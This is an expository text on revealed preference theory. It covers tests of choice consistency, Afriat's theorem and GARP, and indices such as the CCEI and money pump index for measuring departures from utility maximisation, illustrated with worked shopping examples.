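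1. Draw a point for each option.
2. For each observed menu, draw an arrow from every chosen option to every other option in the menu. Mark the arrow as strict if the person did not choose the option it leads to.
3. Work out which options can be reached from which others by following arrows.
4. For each strict arrow from x to y, check whether a path leads from y back to x. If it does, the record fails, and the path together with the arrow shows which choices conflict. If no strict arrow has such a path, the record passes.

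Step 3 can use Warshall's algorithm, which Nishimura and colleagues suggest for a related test that also includes a dominance order. For each option k in turn, the algorithm goes through every pair i and j and records that i reaches j if i reaches k and k reaches j. This takes about n³ operations for n options, or 1,000 for ten. Drawing the arrows takes at most about n² operations per menu.

For large records, a faster method is to use a standard graph search to sort the options into groups whose members can all reach one another. This takes time proportional to the number of options plus the number of arrows. The record fails if and only if a strict arrow joins two options in the same group. With 1,000 options, Warshall's algorithm needs about a billion operations, while the graph has at most 999,000 arrows if the observer draws each only once.

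If the record passes, the observer can also build an ordering from the groups by treating the options in each group as tied and arranging the groups so that every arrow between them points downwards. In the woman's lunches from Monday to Wednesday, each dish forms its own group, and the arrows put burrito above pasta and pasta above sushi. Thursday's choice adds an arrow from sushi to burrito, which joins all three dishes in one group. Every arrow in that group is strict, so the record fails.

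### Relaxing transitivity

The traveller had no view on Ayr against Cork but preferred Cork with a free dinner to Cork without it. Suppose that, when offered all three options, she would accept either Ayr or Cork with the dinner. No ordering could then strictly rationalise her choices.

Her choices satisfy alpha but violate beta. When the menu has only Ayr and plain Cork, she accepts both, but from the full menu she accepts only Ayr of the two. Schenone uses the same pattern, with holidays in Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea, to show that a relation can explain choices perfectly without being transitive. From each menu, the traveller chooses exactly the options that no other option on it beats.

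Choices of this kind satisfy both alpha and *gamma*. Gamma requires that a person who chooses x from menu A and also from menu B choose x from A ∪ B, the menu containing everything in either. Sen proved in 1971 that when every finite menu is observed, alpha and gamma hold if and only if some relation explains the choices in this way.

A hiring panel that shortlists the two best candidates from any list violates gamma. It shortlists the third-best candidate when she appears with either of the top two, but not when she appears with both. No relation between candidates can explain these shortlists. The panel shortlists both candidates on any list of two, so no candidate beats another, yet it rejects someone from a list of three.

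The relation in Sen's theorem must be *acyclic*: its strict preferences never form a cycle. Otherwise, a menu of the options in a cycle would contain no unbeaten option. Even with an acyclic relation, the outcome can depend on how someone divides up a decision. Brandt and Harrenstein give an example in which a beats c and c beats b, but neither a nor b beats the other. From the full menu, only a is unbeaten. But if the person first compares a with c, she eliminates c, and when she then compares a with b, she accepts both.

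*Path independence*, which Charles Plott formulated in 1973, excludes this:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

Path independence requires that choosing from two parts of a menu, and then from the options picked, give the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. The hiring panel meets this condition because drawing up shortlists from two regions and then picking the best two people on them gives the same pair as a single national list would. Yet no relation explains the panel's choices, so path independence does not guarantee that such a relation exists.

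Adding gamma guarantees this, and the relation is then *quasi-transitive*: if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z, but x can tie with y and y with z without x tying with z. The traveller's and the coffee drinker's preferences are both quasi-transitive. When every finite menu is observed, the conditions are related as follows.

| What explains the choices | Necessary and sufficient conditions |
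|---|---|
| An ordering | Alpha and beta |
| A complete, quasi-transitive relation | Path independence and gamma |
| A complete, acyclic relation | Alpha and gamma |

When some menus are missing, there is a simple test for whether choices fit a preference relation that need not be transitive at all, which Border takes from Richter's later work. If x is directly revealed preferred to every option in a menu, the person must choose x from that menu. The three-menu cycle passes this test because a cyclic preference relation explains it.

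Tests for acyclic and quasi-transitive relations are more complicated than the test for an ordering. Bossert and Suzumura attribute this to the lack of a counterpart to the transitive closure. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The observer must turn at least one of these strict preferences into a tie to obtain an acyclic relation, and at least two to obtain a quasi-transitive one. Nothing in the relation determines which preferences to change.

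In their solution, the observer takes each option y that the person leaves unchosen in a menu and names another option x in that menu that beats it. For a complete, acyclic relation, these comparisons must meet two requirements: if x beats y, the person never chooses y from a menu containing x, and no sequence of comparisons returns to its starting point. For a quasi-transitive relation, the first requirement also covers chains: if x beats y and y beats z, the person never chooses z when x is available. A rejected option may have several possible superiors in its menu, so the observer has to search for a set of comparisons that works, whereas Richter's test only requires following comparisons that the choices have already fixed.

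## Testing for best-option choice: Afriat's theorem

Without a dominance order or a ban on ties, a record of single choices passes the weak test whatever the person chose. Purchases are easier to test because an observer can work out from prices what else a shopper could have afforded, and can usually safely assume that she prefers more of a good to less. Afriat's theorem gives the exact condition that purchases must meet under these assumptions.

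### Revealed preference from prices

A shopper buys rice and lentils by weight. Over two weeks, an observer records the following:

| Week | Rice, per kg | Lentils, per kg | What she bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 4 kg rice, 1 kg lentils | £6 |
| 2 | £1 | £1 | 3 kg rice, 5 kg lentils | £8 |

In week 2, the week 1 bundle would have cost £5. She could have bought it again and spent the remaining £3 on another kilogram of rice and two more of lentils. She must like what she bought at least as much as this larger bundle, and she likes the larger bundle more than the week 1 bundle because it has more of both goods. So she strictly prefers the week 2 bundle to the week 1 bundle. Her week 1 choice is not evidence of the opposite preference, because the week 2 bundle would have cost £13 at week 1 prices and she spent only £6.

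Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define two relations for a list of purchases in which the shopper bought bundle xₜ at prices pₜ. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. Then, for any bundle y:

- xₜ is *revealed preferred* to y if pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ, so that she could have afforded y;
- xₜ is *strictly revealed preferred* to y if pₜ·y < pₜ·xₜ, so that buying y would have left her with money to spare.

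The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict step. Under GARP, unlike under congruence, a step is strict only if the rejected bundle was cheaper than the one bought, because the consumer may like a bundle of the same cost just as much.

Suppose that in week 2 she had instead spent £6 on six kilograms of rice and nothing else. That rice would also have cost £6 in week 1, so her week 1 bundle is revealed preferred to it. But the week 1 bundle would have cost only £5 in week 2, so the rice is strictly revealed preferred to that bundle. She stopped buying lentils when their price halved, and the two revealed preferences together violate GARP.

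Her actual purchases satisfy GARP, but so would any others that cost £6 in week 1 and £8 in week 2. Both prices were at least as high in week 1 as in week 2, so a bundle that cost £8 in week 2 would have cost at least £8 in week 1, when her budget was £6. Purchases in two weeks can violate GARP only if the budget lines cross or touch.

### The theorem

Afriat's theorem applies to any finite list of purchases at positive prices, provided that the shopper can buy any quantity of each good. It states that four conditions are equivalent:

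1. Some *locally non-satiated* ordering weakly rationalises the purchases. Under such an ordering, there is always a strictly better bundle as close as we like to any given bundle.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function weakly rationalises the purchases.

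Economists call the inequalities in condition 3 the *Afriat inequalities*. The number uₜ is the utility of bundle xₜ. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2022), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, credit Varian with interpreting λₜ as the utility of a little extra money at the time of purchase t. If xₛ would have cost £2 more than xₜ at that time, its utility can exceed uₜ by at most 2λₜ. (Researchers have also applied the theorem to reward inference, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025).)

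Three steps of the proof are short.

- *Condition 4 implies condition 1.* A strictly increasing utility function always ranks a slightly larger bundle higher.
- *Condition 1 implies condition 2.* If the shopper could have afforded y, then xₜ is at least as good as y. If y was strictly cheaper, she could also have afforded every bundle close enough to y. One of those is better than y, so xₜ is strictly better than y. A cycle with a strict step would therefore make some bundle strictly better than itself.
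- *Condition 3 implies condition 4.* Let U(x) be the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all purchases t. Each of these expressions rises in a straight line as the quantity of any good increases, so their minimum is continuous, concave and strictly increasing. The Afriat inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) = uₜ. If y cost no more than xₜ at prices pₜ, then the expression for t is at most uₜ at y, and so U(y) ≤ U(xₜ).

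### Finding u and λ

The remaining step is to show that the inequalities have a solution whenever the purchases satisfy GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues work from the best bundles downwards, first sorting the purchases into levels. A purchase is on the top level if, whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads to it from another bundle, a chain also leads back. The level of any other purchase depends on the length of the longest sequence of better bundles above it.

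Every purchase on the top level gets u = 0 and λ = 1. On each level below, the observer does two things:

1. Give all purchases on the level the same u, low enough to satisfy every inequality that has a higher purchase on its right-hand side.
2. Give each purchase t on the level a λₜ large enough that uⱼ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xⱼ − xₜ) for every higher purchase j. This is always possible, because a higher bundle must have cost more than xₜ at prices pₜ. Otherwise xₜ would be revealed preferred to it.

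The inequalities between purchases on the same level also hold. Since their u's are equal, the inequalities require only that when the shopper bought either bundle, the other cost at least as much. If the other had cost less, then under GARP it would be on a lower level.

In the example, week 2 is on the top level, so it gets u = 0 and λ = 1. The week 1 bundle cost £3 less than the week 2 bundle at week 2 prices, so its u can be at most −3. At week 1 prices, the week 2 bundle cost £7 more, so λ for week 1 must satisfy 0 ≤ −3 + 7λ, and λ = 1 is large enough. Adding 3 to both utilities changes nothing that matters and gives u = 0 for week 1 and u = 3 for week 2. For x kilograms of rice and y of lentils, the utility function is then

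U(x, y) = min{x + 2y − 6, x + y − 5}.

The week 1 bundle has utility min{0, 0} = 0. Anything she could have afforded that week satisfies x + 2y ≤ 6, so its utility is at most 0. The week 2 bundle has utility min{7, 3} = 3, and anything affordable that week satisfies x + y ≤ 8, so its utility is at most 3. Both purchases were therefore best options under this function, although many other functions also fit them.

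Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat’s Theorem*, use a diagram to show why the λ's are needed. An arrow runs from each purchase t to each purchase s, labelled with the extra cost of xₛ at prices pₜ. In the example, the labels are 7 from week 1 to week 2 and −3 in the other direction. GARP rules out cycles in which no label is positive and at least one is negative. It allows a cycle with labels of 1 and −3, but if both λ's were 1, adding up the inequalities around that cycle would give 0 ≤ −2. Multiplying the first label by a λ of 3 removes the contradiction. When GARP holds, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some set of positive λ's prevents such contradictions in every cycle at once. The observer can then pick any purchase as a starting point and set each uₜ to the smallest total of the multiplied labels along any path from there to t.

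GARP depends only on whether each label is positive, negative or zero. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) proves that whether the Afriat inequalities have a solution also depends only on these signs.

### Running the test

As with WARP, comparing purchases in pairs is enough only when there are two goods. Suppose a shopper buys rice, lentils and oats over three weeks. The prices per kilogram, in that order, are £2, £1 and £2 in week 1, £2, £2 and £1 in week 2, and £1, £2 and £2 in week 3. She buys:

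- bundle 1 in week 1: 2 kg of rice and 1 kg of lentils;
- bundle 2 in week 2: 2 kg of lentils and 1 kg of oats;
- bundle 3 in week 3: 1 kg of rice and 2 kg of oats.

The bundles would have cost the following amounts in each week, with her purchases in bold:

| | Bundle 1 | Bundle 2 | Bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | **£5** | £4 | £6 |
| Week 2 | £6 | **£5** | £4 |
| Week 3 | £4 | £6 | **£5** |

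No two purchases contradict each other, but the record violates GARP because bundle 1 is strictly revealed preferred to bundle 2, bundle 2 to bundle 3, and bundle 3 to bundle 1.

A computer can find such cycles with the graph method used for congruence. It draws an arrow from xₜ to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, then finds the transitive closure with Warshall's algorithm. The record violates GARP if a chain of arrows leads from some xₜ to some xₛ and pₛ·xₜ < pₛ·xₛ. In the example, a chain leads from bundle 1 through bundle 2 to bundle 3, and bundle 1 was cheaper than bundle 3 in week 3.

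For n purchases, this takes about n³ operations. The inductive proof by Fostel and colleagues also gives the u's and λ's in about n³ operations, or about n² if the record has no cycles, even of weak steps. To check only whether the record passes, an observer can use the same graph search as for congruence, which takes about n² operations once the costs are known.

Aguiar and colleagues describe what an observer can still say about someone who is consistent only in pairs. They model her as having several groups of utility functions, perhaps one for each attribute she cares about. She prefers x to y if every function in at least one group ranks x higher. Any two groups must share a function, so she can never prefer both x to y and y to x. But her preferences can cycle over three bundles, and some budgets may then contain no bundle she considers best.

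### Why concavity adds nothing to test

The theorem implies that no finite list of purchases at fixed prices can reveal that a shopper dislikes mixing goods. For example, she might be equally happy with 4 kg of rice or 4 kg of lentils but less happy with 2 kg of each. A concave utility function can't represent these preferences, because under such a function a shopper who likes two bundles equally must like any mixture of them at least as much. This is why condition 4 looks much more demanding than condition 1.

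One reason is that the cost of a mixture lies between the costs of the bundles in it. Whatever the prices, at least one of the two bundles, 4 kg of rice or 4 kg of lentils, costs no more than 2 kg of each. The shopper therefore never buys the mixture, and their purchases look the same as those of someone who likes mixtures more but happens not to choose this one. *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) takes its title from Samuelson's 1950 remark that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness".

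Polisson and Renou point to another reason, which is that the observer can choose the utility numbers freely so long as they keep the same order. They give an example with three purchases:

| Bundle | Prices |
|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Suppose the shopper ranks the bundles in this order, and an observer gives them utilities of 3, 1 and 0. The bundle halfway between the first and last is (3, 1). It costs 8 at the second set of prices, the same as the bundle she bought. A concave function would have to give the halfway bundle a utility of at least 1.5, so she should not have chosen a bundle with a utility of 1. But utilities of ¾, ½ and 0 represent the same order, and concavity then requires only ⅜ for the halfway bundle, which is less than the ½ for the one she bought. An observer can always avoid the conflict by making the steps in utility smaller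 towards the top of the ranking.

This freedom disappears when the sizes of utility differences have meaning, as they do in expected utility theory, so concavity becomes testable. For ordinary purchases, fitting a concave function does not show that the shopper likes variety.

### GARP and SARP

GARP allows several bundles to tie for best at the same prices. The strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP) rules out such ties, because it treats each purchase as better than every other bundle the shopper could have afforded, including those that cost just as much.

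Suppose rice and lentils both cost £1 a kilogram in two successive weeks, while the price of oats rises from £1 to £2. A shopper buys 2 kg of rice and 1 kg each of lentils and oats in the first week. In the second, she buys 2 kg of lentils and 1 kg each of rice and oats. Each bundle costs £4 at the first week's prices and £5 at the second week's. Her purchases satisfy GARP because she may like the bundles equally, but they violate SARP because she could have bought either bundle for the same money in either week.

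Purchases satisfy SARP if and only if some ordering with a single best bundle for every budget rationalises them. Dziewulski and colleagues trace this result to Matzkin and Richter (1991) and Lee and Wong (2005). The utility function can also be strictly concave. Matzkin and Richter construct such a function by subtracting a small curved term from each straight-line expression in Afriat's function.

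The two-week record of rice and lentils satisfies SARP because it contains no cycles. The function U above still has ties, since it makes 6 kg of rice just as good as what she bought in week 1. A slightly curved function would make each purchase the single best option.

### Any menus and any dominance order

Afriat's proof relies on prices and quantities, but similar tests work for other kinds of choice. Suppose an experimenter offers someone two menus:

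- She can have £10 for certain or a 50% chance of £20, and she takes the chance of £20.
- She can have a 90% chance of £10 or a 60% chance of £20, and she takes the chance of £10.

The menus share no options, so her choices satisfy congruence. But they conflict if the experimenter assumes she prefers a higher chance of the same prize. Her first choice implies that a 50% chance of £20 is at least as good as £10 for certain, and so better than a 90% chance of £10. Her second choice implies that a 90% chance of £10 is at least as good as a 60% chance of £20, and so better than a 50% chance of £20.

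Nishimura and colleagues' exact test for any dominance order captures this reasoning and can also be written as a general version of GARP. A chosen option x is revealed preferred to y if the menu contained y or something that dominates y, and strictly revealed preferred if the menu contained something that strictly dominates y. The choices pass if and only if no cycle of these preferences contains a strict step. To test this, the observer can first check that the person never chose an option when something that strictly dominates it was available, then run the same algorithm as before.

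That first check can reject even a record with one choice. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a person buys assets that pay out in one of two equally likely events. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if its event happens, and tickets cost £2 for the first event and £1 for the second. She buys one ticket for the first event, which gives her a 50% chance of £10. For the same money, two tickets for the second event would have given her a 50% chance of £20. Her choice satisfies GARP, because a single purchase can't form a cycle and she might prefer tickets for the first event. But if she cares only about her chances of winning each amount, no ordering explains her choice.

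The general theorem guarantees an ordering but not a utility function. Nishimura and colleagues show that a continuous utility function also exists if the observer has finitely many menus and both the options and the dominance order meet certain mathematical conditions. Such a function helps with prediction because any new menu that is closed and bounded also contains an option that maximizes it. The theorem does not guarantee that the function is concave, since some options, such as job offers, cannot be mixed.

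### How this compares with Richter's theorem

Both theorems apply to any collection of menus, finite or infinite, and both forbid cycles with a strict step. They differ in what makes a step strict and in what the ordering must explain.

| | Richter | Nishimura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the record lists | Every best option on each menu | At least one best option on each menu |
| What the ordering must do | Make the chosen options exactly the best | Make the chosen options best and respect the dominance order |
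| x is revealed preferred to y if | she chose x when y was available | she chose x when y, or something that dominates y, was available |
| The preference is strict if | she did not choose y | something available strictly dominates y |
| If nothing dominates anything else | Some records still fail | Every record passes |

The proofs are also alike, since both use an extension theorem to fill in the missing comparisons.

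An observer who knows every acceptable option and has a dominance order can combine the two tests. Nishimura and colleagues prove that some ordering that strictly respects the dominance order rationalises the choices if and only if two conditions hold. Congruence must hold for chains that include dominance steps as well as choices, and no such chain may lead from an option to another that strictly dominates it. If no option dominates any other, the result reduces to Richter's theorem.

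### Indivisible goods

Shoppers who buy goods in whole units can violate GARP even when they always choose their best option. Suppose a melon costs £3 and a pineapple £2, and a shopper buys a melon. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys a pineapple. Each time she could have bought the other fruit and saved £1, so her purchases violate GARP. But if she likes the two fruits equally and cares only about fruit, both choices were best, because the extra £1 would not have bought her any more fruit.

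Her choices pass the general test, as they should. With £3 to spend, her menu each week was a melon, a pineapple or nothing, and no option on it contained more fruit than the one she turned down, so neither step is strict.

GARP becomes valid again if the shopper can spend her change on a divisible good. She would then have bought the cheaper fruit and spent the extra £1 on more of that good. Dziewulski and colleagues credit this result to Polisson and Quah, and note that it holds even if the observer never sees how much of the divisible good she buys.

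### Infinitely many purchases

Reny proved in 2015 that GARP remains the exact test for infinitely many purchases, but the utility function may not be continuous or concave. In practice, economists get infinite records when they estimate *Engel curves*, which describe how a person's purchases at fixed prices change with her income. Nishimura and colleagues show that a continuous utility function can explain a finite set of Engel curves satisfying GARP if purchases change continuously with income.

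In *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, De Pascale and Pegon (2026) relax GARP to forbid only cycles in which every step is strict. Their theorem covers any set of purchases, including those at zero or negative prices. Its conclusion is weaker, because the utility function must rank each purchase above bundles that were strictly cheaper but may rank a bundle of the same cost higher. The shopper who switched to 6 kg of rice would pass this test, because one of the two steps in her cycle was between bundles of equal cost. Dziewulski and colleagues describe another interpretation of the weaker condition for finite records, in which the shopper notices a difference between two bundles only when it is large enough.

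### Nonlinear budgets and convex preferences

Quantity discounts and rationing produce budgets without straight edges. Forges and Minelli showed in 2009 that, for many such budgets, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function fits them. But passing GARP no longer guarantees that the choices fit a concave utility function, or even preferences with the weaker property of *convexity*, which requires a mixture of two bundles to be at least as good as the worse of the two.

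Suppose a shop sells rice for £1 a kilogram and lentils for £2, and limits each customer to 4 kg of rice. A shopper spends £11 on 1 kg of rice and 5 kg of lentils. The next week, the shop swaps the prices and limits lentils to 4 kg instead, and she spends £11 on 5 kg of rice and 1 kg of lentils. Each bundle would have broken the limit in the other week, so her purchases satisfy GARP and reveal nothing about how she ranks the two bundles.

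However, no convex ordering under which more is better can explain her two purchases. In either week, she could have bought 3 kg of each good for £9 and had £2 left to buy more. Since more is better, both purchases must be strictly better than this mixture. But convexity requires the mixture to be at least as good as one of them.

Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, extend this argument to an exact test. Any finite group of purchased bundles has a member that is worst or tied for worst. Starting from the group, the observer repeatedly adds mixtures of bundles already in the set and any bundle revealed preferred to one of them. Under a convex ordering, everything added is at least as good as the worst member, so that member cannot be strictly revealed preferred to anything in the set. An increasing and convex ordering fits a finite list of purchases if and only if every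 group has a member that is not strictly revealed preferred to anything in the set built from that group.

A record of n purchases has 2ⁿ − 1 groups, but Quah and Tang's algorithm needs at most n checks. It starts with all the purchases, removes every bundle that could be the worst, and repeats the check on the rest. The record passes if the algorithm removes every bundle, and fails if at some stage it can't remove any. In the rationing example it can't remove any at the first check, since both purchases are strictly revealed preferred to the mixture.

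Quah and Tang also identify when an observer can skip this test. GARP is enough for a convex ordering if two sets are convex for every budget: the bundles that the shopper could not buy, and the bundles not strictly dominated by any that the shopper could buy. Both sets are convex under many quantity discounts and for budgets with straight edges, which explains why Afriat needed no extra test for convexity. The first set is not convex in the rationing example. In the first week, the shopper could buy 3 kg of each good, but that bundle lies halfway between two that the shopper could not buy: 6 kg of lentils, which cost too much, and 6 kg of rice, which exceeded the limit.

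Even when a convex ordering exists, it may have to be discontinuous. Quah and Tang show this with an example of two purchases, contradicting an equivalence that Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock published in 2014. They also prove a convex version of Richter's theorem for closed budgets whose unaffordable bundles form a convex set. If the shopper never chooses a bundle when she could have had more of some good and no less of any other, an increasing and convex ordering strictly rationalises her choices exactly when they satisfy congruence and she accepts every affordable mixture of the bundles she accepts from each budget.

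## Measuring how far choices depart from an ordering

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and most long records fail it. A shopper who makes one inconsistent choice in a hundred purchases can fail, as can one who buys at random, so economists also measure how serious the violations are.

Suppose a shopper buys rice and lentils in two successive weeks:

| Week | Rice, per kg | Lentils, per kg | What she bought | Total | Cost of the other week's bundle |
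|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 1 kg rice, 4 kg lentils | £9 | £6 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 kg rice, 1 kg lentils | £9 | £6 |

Each week she bought mostly the more expensive food, although she could have bought the other week's bundle for £3 less. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, so her purchases violate GARP.

### Three measures of the same conflict

Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures how far the budgets must shrink for the contradiction to disappear. For a fraction e, bundle xₜ counts as revealed preferred to y only if pₜ·y ≤ e pₜ·xₜ, and as strictly revealed preferred only if pₜ·y < e pₜ·xₜ. The CCEI is the largest e, up to 1, at which no cycle contains a strict step, or the limit these values approach if there is no largest. At e = 2/3, the shopper's £9 budgets shrink to £6, exactly the cost of the other week's bundle, so neither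 step is strict. At any larger e both steps are strict, so her CCEI is 2/3. For longer records, a computer can find the index by repeatedly halving the range of possible values and running the GARP test each time.

The *Houtman–Maks index* is the largest share of the record that passes the test. Dropping either week leaves a single purchase, which has nothing to conflict with, so the index is 1/2. The definition does not depend on prices, so it also applies to other kinds of menu. In the four days of cafeteria lunches, dropping Thursday leaves three choices that fit an ordering without ties, so the index is 3/4.

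The *money pump index*, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011, measures what a trader could earn from the inconsistency. The trader buys her week 2 bundle at week 1 prices and her week 1 bundle at week 2 prices, for £6 each. He then sells her each bundle for the £9 she was willing to pay. His £6 profit is a third of her £18 total spending, so the index is 1/3. When a record has many cycles, researchers usually report the mean or median index. A consistent record scores 0 on this index but 1 on the other two.

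### Where the measures go wrong

The CCEI can equal 1 even when the record fails. This happens with the earlier shopper who switched to 6 kg of rice when the price of lentils halved. She spent £6 each week, and one step in her cycle joins two bundles that cost the same. Shrinking the budgets even slightly removes that step, so her CCEI is 1.

Her money pump index is 1/12, because the trader could make £1 on £12 of spending. But if she had bought one more gram of rice, her purchase would have cost slightly too much in the first week, and the index would have dropped to 0. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, compares this defect with that of the CCEI, which changes smoothly but can equal 1 even when GARP fails. The money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump after a tiny change in what someone buys. Andrews also shows that an experimenter can avoid the CCEI's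 problem by drawing prices independently from continuous distributions. If each choice also uses up the budget and depends only on that round's prices and income, then with probability one, a CCEI of 1 means that GARP holds. This result isn't guaranteed for ordinary shop prices.

The CCEI also depends on the worst conflict in a record, not on how often conflicts occur. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who buy two goods over ten periods of alternating prices. Alice spends 90% of her budget on the second good in every period except the tenth, when she spends 90% on the first. Bob switches between these two choices every period. Both have a CCEI of 0.8 and a mean money pump, across conflicting pairs of purchases, of 30% of spending. The Houtman–Maks index distinguishes them because it keeps nine of Alice's purchases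 but only five of Bob's.

However, the Houtman–Maks index does not depend on the size of a conflict. If the rice and lentil shopper could have saved a penny each week instead of £3, her index would still be 1/2, although her CCEI would be almost 1 and her money pump index almost 0. Computing the index is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large record, and even good approximations are hard to find. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* gives an exact method in which the number of variables is proportional to the number of purchases, rather than to its square as in the best earlier method.

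Other indices are meant to reflect both the size and the number of conflicts. Varian's index lets each budget shrink by a different amount, which helps to show which purchases cause the conflicts. Dean and Martin's *minimum cost index* weights each revealed preference by the difference in price between the chosen bundle and the rejected one. It is the smallest total weight that must be removed to break every cycle, divided by total spending. For the rice and lentil shopper, removing one £3 comparison is enough, and total spending is £18, so the index is 3/18, or 1/6.

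In practice the indices rank people in much the same order. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, computed four indices for 1,055 people in two settings and found an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs. The choice of index therefore matters less for identifying the more consistent people than for interpreting their scores.

### What a CCEI of 0.9 means

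Many empirical papers interpret a CCEI of 0.8 as a sign that a consumer wasted 20% of her income. Echenique objects that waste implies a goal she could have reached for less money, and these papers never specify that goal. It cannot be the utility she was maximising, because no utility function under which more is better fits a record that fails GARP. It also cannot simply be owning the bundles she bought, because in one of his examples a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 could have saved 35% by buying each of her two bundles at the other's prices.

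Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the CCEI in terms of money. If someone has a CCEI of 0.9, then under some continuous, increasing utility function, she could never have saved much more than 10% on a purchase and been just as well off. Under every continuous, increasing utility function, she could have saved about 10% or more on at least one purchase and been just as well off.

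In the rice and lentil record, the amount she could have saved depends on the utility function. For x kilograms of rice and y of lentils, U(x, y) = min{x + 2y, 2x + y} gives both of her bundles a utility of 6. Buying 2 kg of each food would have given the same utility for £6 in either week, so she could have saved a third both times. Under U(x, y) = x + 2y, she could have saved nothing in week 1, but in week 2 she could have reached the same utility with 3 kg of lentils for £3, saving two thirds. Under any function, the larger of the two savings is at least a third, because whichever bundle she likes at least as much as the other, she could have bought it for £6 in the week when she spent £9 on the other.

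The index therefore describes the purchase with the worst loss under the most favourable utility function and does not add up losses across purchases. Echenique accepts this interpretation and recommends that researchers use its exact wording. Polisson and Quah argue that it suits shop data particularly well, because an observer usually sees only part of what someone buys, and money saved on food can be spent on other things.

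The interpretation does not make differences between scores easier to compare. Echenique gives an example with four goods in which the CCEI rises from 0.42 to 0.50 as a person's two sets of tastes move further apart. He measures the distance by how differently she divides her spending under each, and concedes that this measure is arbitrary. There is also no natural threshold for a good enough score, and Varian suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons".

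### Differences too small to notice

Another interpretation of the CCEI comes from psychology. People notice that one light is brighter than another only if the ratio of their intensities exceeds some threshold, the *just-noticeable difference*, and something similar seems to hold for quantities and numbers. Dziewulski (2022), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, applies this idea to choice. In his model, a person takes x from a menu only if

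u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y) for every option y on the menu,

where u is her utility function and δ(y) is a positive threshold. She may miss the best option, but only by an amount within the threshold. The model fits exactly the records that pass the weaker form of GARP described earlier, which forbids only cycles made up entirely of strict steps.

Suppose a shopper is sure to notice that one bundle is bigger than another only if it contains at least λ times as much of every good, in the same proportions. Her choice of x then shows a strict preference over y only if she could have afforded λ times y, meaning y cost at most 1/λ of what she spent. This is the same comparison the CCEI makes with e = 1/λ. A CCEI of 0.9 corresponds to a threshold of about 11%, which is plausible for someone judging bags of vegetables by eye. The rice and lentil shopper's score of 2/3 corresponds to 50%, so she would have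 to overlook that one bundle was almost 50% larger than another.

Dziewulski shows that an observer can still learn about u from such records and use it to predict choices, assuming the inconsistencies come from the person's limited ability to tell options apart. If she changed her mind or misread the prices, u may not describe what she wanted.

### How often random choices would pass

A high score means little if almost any set of choices would earn it. Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers compare people with simulated shoppers who pick a random point on each budget line. In the rice and lentil example, the two lines cross at 3 kg of each food. A random shopper violates GARP only if she buys less than 3 kg of rice in week 1 and less than 3 kg of lentils in week 2. She could buy up to 9 kg of rice in week 1 and up to 9 kg of lentils in week 2, so each of these has a 1/3 chance. The chance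 of a violation is therefore 1/9, and random choices would pass eight times out of nine.

Economists call a test's ability to catch such behaviour its *power*. More purchases and more budget lines that cross both increase it. Researchers can also correct the results for it:

- Selten's measure of predictive success takes the share of people who pass and subtracts the share of all possible choices that would pass. A test that everything passes earns zero. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to individual scores by subtracting the average CCEI of random choices on the same budgets.
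- Cherchye and colleagues' permutation test keeps a person's budgets but shuffles her own spending shares among them thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled records score higher than the real one, the test classes her as an approximate utility maximiser.

Random choosers are an imperfect benchmark. Echenique gives an example with three goods in which two experiments differ only in which good is cheap in the second round, so random choices may score equally well in both. But someone whose tastes shift from the second good to the third has a CCEI of about 0.2 in one experiment and commits no violation in the other.

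### Power falls as goods are added

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that GARP becomes easier to satisfy as the number of goods grows. For a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that violate it shrinks exponentially, provided that relative prices stay within fixed limits and keep varying across goods. In an illustration with two budgets, adding a third good raises the share of choices that pass from 82% to about 95%.

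For each step in a cycle from one purchase to another, the proof divides each good's price at the first purchase by its price at the second, measuring each price relative to the budget at that purchase. The second bundle was affordable at the first purchase if the average of these ratios, weighted by spending on each good in the second bundle, is at most 1. Around the cycle, the ratios for any one good multiply to 1. If the ratios differ between goods, their simple average must therefore exceed 1 on at least one step. On that step, the shopper must have concentrated her spending on goods with low ratios to bring the weighted average down to 1 or less.

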